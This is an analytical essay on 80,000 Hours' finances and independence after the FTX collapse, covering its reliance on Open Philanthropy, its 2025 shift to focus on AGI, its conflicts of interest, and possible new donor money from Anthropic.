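The FTX collapse led to a change of chief executive at 80,000 Hours. Howie Lempel, who had taken over from Benjamin Todd in May 2022, went on leave to become interim chief executive of Effective Ventures' British charity, and Brenton Mayer filled in for him. Lempel didn't return to the post, and 80,000 Hours appointed Niel Bowerman as its permanent chief executive in January 2024, more than a year after the collapse. In the meantime, its managers spent much more of their time dealing with the rest of the Effective Ventures group.

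The collapse also made it harder to predict how much money 80,000 Hours could raise. Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* noted that the FTX Foundation had quickly become a major funder of effective altruist organisations. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it announced that it would raise its bar for grants. Groups that had lost FTX funding were likely to turn to Open Philanthropy just as it became more selective.

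80,000 Hours still planned to grow quickly. Its baseline budget, excluding marketing, was $8.8 million for 2023 and $13.7 million for 2024. It warned that how much it could raise would depend heavily on the funding landscape, and said it wanted more people and organisations to donate.

In 2024, 80,000 Hours spent about 55% of what it had planned, excluding marketing and grantmaking. After Open Philanthropy's larger grants in 2023, hiring limited its growth more than funding did. It had planned to expand its core team from 25 to 37 people in 2023, but had the equivalent of only 31 full-time staff in 2024. The FTX collapse caused at least one of the changes of chief executive that the organisation later blamed for part of its slow growth. The collapse therefore probably harmed 80,000 Hours more through disruption to its leadership than through lost funding.

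### Leaving Effective Ventures

In November 2023, the trustees of the British charity decided to turn all its projects into independent organisations. Being part of one charity had made it easier to start new projects, because they could share its registration and central staff. But it also meant that when FTX's gifts to other projects led to legal claims and a regulator's inquiry, these involved the charity that held 80,000 Hours' money, whether or not 80,000 Hours had received FTX money itself.

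80,000 Hours announced its departure in December 2023 and completed it on 1 April 2025. It expected the move to give it more legal, financial and reputational independence. It now consists of the 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, and 80,000 Hours Limited, a non-profit that is not a charity. Both are British, and each has its own board.

A staff member explained on the Effective Altruism Forum why 80,000 Hours has both a charity and an ordinary non-profit company. The Charity Commission wouldn't clearly regard some of its work as charitable, such as advising someone who is considering a job at a for-profit company. If 80,000 Hours were only a charity, it would have to restrict that work, which would be awkward for an adviser that specialises in AI, since companies build the most advanced systems. Without a charity, donations would be much less tax-efficient, because a British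 charity can claim an extra 25p from the government for every pound that an eligible taxpayer gives, and an ordinary non-profit company can't. 80,000 Hours therefore accepted the extra complexity of having both, and the charity pays only for work that is clearly charitable.

The charity's purposes are fairly narrow. The Charity Commission's *Governing document* page lists three:

- helping people up to the age of 25 with career advice, particularly about careers in the charity, voluntary and non-profit sector;
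- educating the public about working in that sector;
- supporting research into the causes and relief of poverty.

AI isn't mentioned, though educating people about non-profit work could include a lot of material on AI safety. The split also makes 80,000 Hours' finances harder to follow, because the charity has to file its accounts with the Charity Commission but the company doesn't. The Commission's records alone may not show everything 80,000 Hours raises and spends.

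## Whether reliance on one funder limits independence

In December 2023, 80,000 Hours asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for $1.2 million. Open Philanthropy had already provided 80% of the organization's general budget for the nine months to June 2024, and 80,000 Hours wanted other donors to supply the rest. That budget excluded marketing, which Open Philanthropy was also funding. If monthly marketing costs matched the 2024 average, Open Philanthropy's share of the combined total was about 85%.

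One commenter wasn't persuaded, writing that 80,000 Hours talked about diversifying but still got 80% of its money from one donor, and that both organisations had become much more longtermist (giving more priority to the long-run future). The commenter asked why anyone else should give if Open Philanthropy was going to prop up 80,000 Hours because this served its own aims. Niel Bowerman replied that 80,000 Hours had been interested in longtermism for several years before its first Open Philanthropy grant, and that people who didn't find its focus areas pressing could reasonably be less interested in donating.

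Bowerman's reply addresses the suspicion that money had shaped the organisation's views, but not the commenter's question about giving. If Open Philanthropy would fill any funding gap, a $10,000 gift to 80,000 Hours mostly saves Open Philanthropy $10,000, even if everyone's beliefs are sincere.

The suspicion also conflates three different effects. Open Philanthropy may have picked a group it already agreed with, 80,000 Hours may have changed its views to suit its funder, or the funding may have determined which like-minded groups grew. Proof that 80,000 Hours held its views early would be evidence against the second effect, but not against the other two.

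### What 80,000 Hours published before 2017

Bowerman was right about longtermism. Benjamin Todd set out the argument for it in 80,000 Hours' *How important are future generations?* (2013), more than three years before the first grant. He supposed that humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next billion years, and then a 1% chance of settling other planets, where civilisation could last for hundreds of trillions of years. The expected length of the future is then at least 10 billion years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth an expected 10,000 years of civilisation. Todd found the argument plausible, but thought it left the choice of cause very unclear.

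AI took longer to reach the top of 80,000 Hours' list of priorities. *Which cause is most effective?* (2014) ranked global catastrophic risks third out of eleven causes, scoring them high on importance and low on tractability. It cited artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, as an example of a dangerous new technology. *The four big challenges* (2015) singled out AI as one of the most neglected risks but still listed global poverty first.

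80,000 Hours has ranked AI risk first since 2016, according to its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* notes that the scores from that year implied AI risk was over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries. This was a large jump from 2015, and it came in the year when Open Philanthropy was preparing its first grant. Because an organisation can try to please a funder before any money arrives, the 2016 ranking is weaker evidence of independence than the 2013 post. Still, 80,000 Hours had been moving in this direction for three years, so the 2016 change can be explained without a funder's influence.

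However, Todd's 2013 post summarised research by Nick Beckstead, who was then a trustee of 80,000 Hours' parent charity and later investigated the first grant for Open Philanthropy. The early agreement between the two organisations therefore came partly from his influence on both. Funding did not cause the agreement, since no grant existed yet, but the two groups did not reach the same conclusion independently. This also makes it easy to see why Open Philanthropy chose to fund 80,000 Hours.

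### The 2025 decision to focus on AGI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. It argued in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, that few people were working on the risks, and that there was limited time to act before laws and norms were settled. It would keep its old articles online but publish almost nothing new on unrelated topics. It called the decision a bet that might not succeed.

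Advisers had already been giving priority to people interested in AI risk, so the change made little difference to their work. It made a large difference to the podcast, which planned to devote about 80% of its main episodes to AI, up from about 40% over the previous two years.

Many commenters on the announcement were unhappy. Rockwell argued that smaller projects couldn't soon replace a career adviser with thirteen years of public trust. zdgroff, who works on AI full-time, thought there was too much uncertainty about the top cause for a central organisation to focus entirely on one. JWS warned that outsiders might see the change as a "surprising and suspicious convergence" unless 80,000 Hours showed it understood the opposing case, and suggested interviewing more sceptics on the podcast. David Mathers objected to 80,000 Hours' use of a public forecast about AGI, because a system could meet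 the forecast's criteria without being able to do most people's jobs. Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy.

A later forum post, *The soul of EA is in trouble*, complained that 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring that the search for the best cause was over. Koehler, who led the website team, replied that people and organisations have always had to aim at some intermediate goal on the way to doing good.

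These objections are about judgement, audience and community. Donors came up mostly in passing, as when a commenter called Jason said he was generally fine with the change if staff, leadership and donors wanted it. The absence of an accusation proves little, but there is better evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy pushed 80,000 Hours into the change:

- AI had been its top-ranked problem for about nine years.
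- Its largest run of grants came in 2023, when most podcast episodes were about other things, so it didn't need to narrow its focus to get the money.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism belonged to the same group of charities, which relied on the same funder, and it chose the opposite course. Oscar Howie, its chief of staff, wrote under the announcement that it would go on promoting the movement's principles without committing to any one cause.

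The comparison with the Centre for Effective Altruism isn't decisive, because Open Philanthropy may have been happy for one grantee to specialise and another to stay broad. But together these facts make it seem unlikely that 80,000 Hours changed its views to suit Open Philanthropy.

The funding probably made the decision much easier. An organisation that relied on thousands of small gifts would have had to consider how many donors cared mainly about poverty or animals and would stop giving. 80,000 Hours risked losing part of its audience but very little of its income. Its staff could therefore act on their beliefs independently of everyone except the main funder.

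Hiring and turnover have a similar effect, even if donors say nothing. People who think AI is the most pressing problem are more likely to apply, and those who stop thinking so are more likely to leave.

### Which groups get to grow

The effect of Open Philanthropy's money on growth is the hardest to dismiss. It helped 80,000 Hours grow from five staff in 2016 to 31 in 2024, and commenters in 2025 were upset partly because no organisation of similar size existed to take over the work 80,000 Hours was giving up. Probably Good, which advises on a wider range of causes, and Animal Advocacy Careers were both much smaller. 80,000 Hours hasn't tried to keep rivals down. In a comment on the 2023 appeal, someone who had helped set up Probably Good praised the encouragement and help 80,000 Hours staff had given. But rivals still need money to pay staff, and a funder can shape the advice people hear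 just by choosing which adviser to make well known.

Jacob Davis makes a broader version of this complaint in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). He reports that Coefficient Giving made roughly $840 million in grants in 2025, with nearly $490 million going to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. Davis argues that AI safety funding spreads money around a self-selecting community of researchers and activists. He also doubts that AI safety is tractable, or that it is economically neglected when investors value Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as focused on safety, at more than a trillion dollars.

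But his spending figures stop at 2025, and Reid has since reported a further $3.5 billion from Moskovitz and Tuna for GiveWell's recommendations in 2027 and 2028. Anthropic's valuation is also a poor measure of neglect, since investors are paying for a company that builds and sells AI. 80,000 Hours made this distinction in 2015 when it contrasted a handful of safety researchers with the tens of thousands of computer scientists making machines more capable. The charge of self-selection is harder to answer, because an adviser that recruits people into a field with money from the field's largest grantmaker is bound to look like part of a closed circle.

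### Conflicts of interest

80,000 Hours has several conflicts of interest, whether or not it acts on them. The most obvious is its job board, which advertises posts at its main funder and at many organisations that the funder supports. Leaving these posts out would make the board useless to anyone looking for work in AI safety, but 80,000 Hours presents the board as a selection of promising jobs, so each listing is also a recommendation. For global health and some other areas, 80,000 Hours now relies more on external evaluators such as GiveWell. This check isn't fully separate either, because Moskovitz and Tuna spend so much on GiveWell's recommendations.

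The headhunting service raises a similar problem. It sends lists of candidates to employers in AI safety and governance, and 80,000 Hours counts the resulting hires as evidence of its impact. When a grantee of Open Philanthropy hires someone from a list, Open Philanthropy has paid for both the search and the job. This may be a good use of money, but the hire shows only that two organisations with the same funder agreed on a candidate.

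The 80,000 Hours podcast has interviewed Open Philanthropy staff, including Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra. An interviewer whose organisation depends on the guest's employer for funding has a reason to avoid hard questions. Listeners can at least hear the questions and judge for themselves, but job seekers never see which vacancies 80,000 Hours rejected for its job board.

The most awkward case is 80,000 Hours' use of its funder's research as proof of its success. In its 2023 appeal, 80,000 Hours cited a 2020 Open Philanthropy survey that ranked it second among influences on respondents' careers. The ranking gave more weight to people whose careers Open Philanthropy considered more valuable. An organisation that steers people towards careers its funder values will naturally do well on this measure. To its credit, 80,000 Hours explained the weighting and also gave the unweighted rankings.

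In the 2024 EA Survey, a separate poll of the movement, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved, according to the *80,000 Hours review*. This suggests that 80,000 Hours is good at bringing people into effective altruism, but it doesn't show whether their careers then do more good. Much of the data that bears on that is private. When a reader asked for evidence of cost-effectiveness in 2023, 80,000 Hours said that it couldn't share a lot of the data because it contained personal details or came from other people's analyses.

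Several people have also held more than one role. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* recounts that Beckstead and MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, were among the founders of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which took in 80,000 Hours. Beckstead assessed 80,000 Hours for Open Philanthropy and later ran the FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised. In a small movement, the people who know an organisation best are often its friends, so getting informed judgements means accepting some overlap. But until the parent charity tightened its rules in 2022, it relied largely on individuals to notice and disclose their own conflicts of interest.

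In 2021, Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn had led its first large funding round and that Moskovitz had taken part. Both have also funded 80,000 Hours, Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours advises people on whether to take jobs at AI companies such as Anthropic, which creates a conflict of interest because its main funder has invested in one of them. Giving all the profits from that investment to charity wouldn't remove the conflict, because a higher share price would mean more money to give away.

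Geoffrey Miller, another commenter on the 2025 announcement, criticised 80,000 Hours' advice but didn't blame donors for it. He accused the organisation of doing a lot of harm by encouraging young effective altruists to join AI companies, which he thinks used them to look responsible while racing ahead. Koehler replied that she and others at 80,000 Hours were much less pessimistic than Miller about AGI going well. The announcement gave working at an AI company as an example of a role in which someone could accidentally do a great deal of harm. An organisation trying to please an Anthropic investor would probably not volunteer that warning, though it falls well short of advising people not to work at AI companies.

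80,000 Hours has some safeguards. It names many of its large donors, and its two new boards share only one member, Anna Weldon. But having its own boards doesn't by itself make it independent of its funder, and the *80,000 Hours review* introduces the boards without describing any rules for conflicts that involve donors.

80,000 Hours set a better example in 2014, when it rated prioritisation research highly and warned readers on the same page that it might be biased because its parent charity supported that cause. It argued that the conflict had arisen innocently, because it had chosen work it thought was important, and that the greater danger was becoming unable to change its mind later. It could easily add a similar warning beside a funder's job advert.

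### The case for one large donor

Relying on one funder has advantages. Unlike someone giving $500, a grantmaker that gives millions has the resources to spot-check records and question managers, as Beckstead did in 2017, and can ask to see sensitive data in confidence.

Relying on one large funder also saves a lot of work. Replacing 80% of a $10.4 million budget with gifts of $25,000 would take more than 330 donors every year, and managers would spend much of their time finding them and keeping them happy. A two-year grant also makes hiring easier, as 80,000 Hours argued in 2018.

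Having many donors doesn't guarantee honest priorities either. *Buying good*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when causes compete for donors, their success may depend more on attracting attention and money than on being right. A career adviser competing for donors might play down unpopular conclusions. A fundraising department would probably have advised 80,000 Hours against focusing so narrowly on AI.

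But these advantages depend on the funder using its access, and Open Philanthropy's published explanations of its grants became much less detailed as the grants grew. Public scrutiny can also weaken, because a charity that isn't fundraising has less reason to explain itself to the public. The *80,000 Hours review* of mid-2025 says that because 80,000 Hours wasn't fundraising, it first considered not publishing an external review. It settled on a short version and warned that this was more positive than a full one would have been.

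### What would happen if the funder left

If 80,000 Hours had a budget of $10.4 million and lost a donor who provided 80% of it, about $2.1 million would remain. That is less than the $2.39 million it spent in 2019, when it had 12 staff, and would pay for about six staff at the 2024 average cost per person.

Reserves would delay the cuts. In 2023, 80,000 Hours aimed to hold enough to keep running for 12 months. If that meant $10.4 million, and other donors kept giving, the reserves would cover the $8.3 million annual gap for 15 months. If 80,000 Hours halved its spending immediately, they would last more than three years, long enough to look for new donors or refuse a demand it disagreed with.

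Finding replacements would still be difficult. Everything the other named donors have ever given would fill the gap for less than two years. This matters even if Open Philanthropy never threatens to withdraw its funding, because everyone who has seen the budget can work it out. Most of its grants were for general support, which leaves spending decisions to 80,000 Hours, but any manager choosing between two plans would know that Open Philanthropy was the riskiest donor to disappoint.

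### Diversification and money from Anthropic

80,000 Hours has said since 2014 that it wants to rely less on its largest donor. Its 2023 appeal was a modest attempt, since Open Philanthropy would still have paid 80% of the general budget even if the appeal had fully succeeded. 80,000 Hours later closed the round without saying in its update how much it had raised. Its pause in fundraising in 2025 made sense for an organisation with enough money, but it is best to look for other donors before needing them.

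The most likely source of new money is Anthropic. In September 2026, the critic Émile Torres predicted in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that the IPO would bring effective altruism billions of dollars, a prospect that worries Torres. Two months later, Jacobin reported that the company had gone public at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a 0.001% stake is worth $15 million, more than 80,000 Hours spent in 2024. A few people with stakes that size could replace Coefficient Giving's grants for a year or two.

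Gifts from Anthropic employees would give 80,000 Hours more donors, and probably more freedom to disagree with Coefficient Giving. But these donors wouldn't be independent sources of income if their wealth all depended on Anthropic's share price. Anthropic is a very different business from FTX, whose collapse quickly wiped out paper fortunes, but its shares could still fall far enough to stop the gifts.

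The new money would also worsen the conflict of interest in 80,000 Hours' career advice. The organization would be advising people on whether to work at Anthropic while taking donations from people who got rich there, some of whom might be hiring. It could limit the damage by naming its large donors' employers, or by publishing how much of its income comes from people with shares in AI companies.
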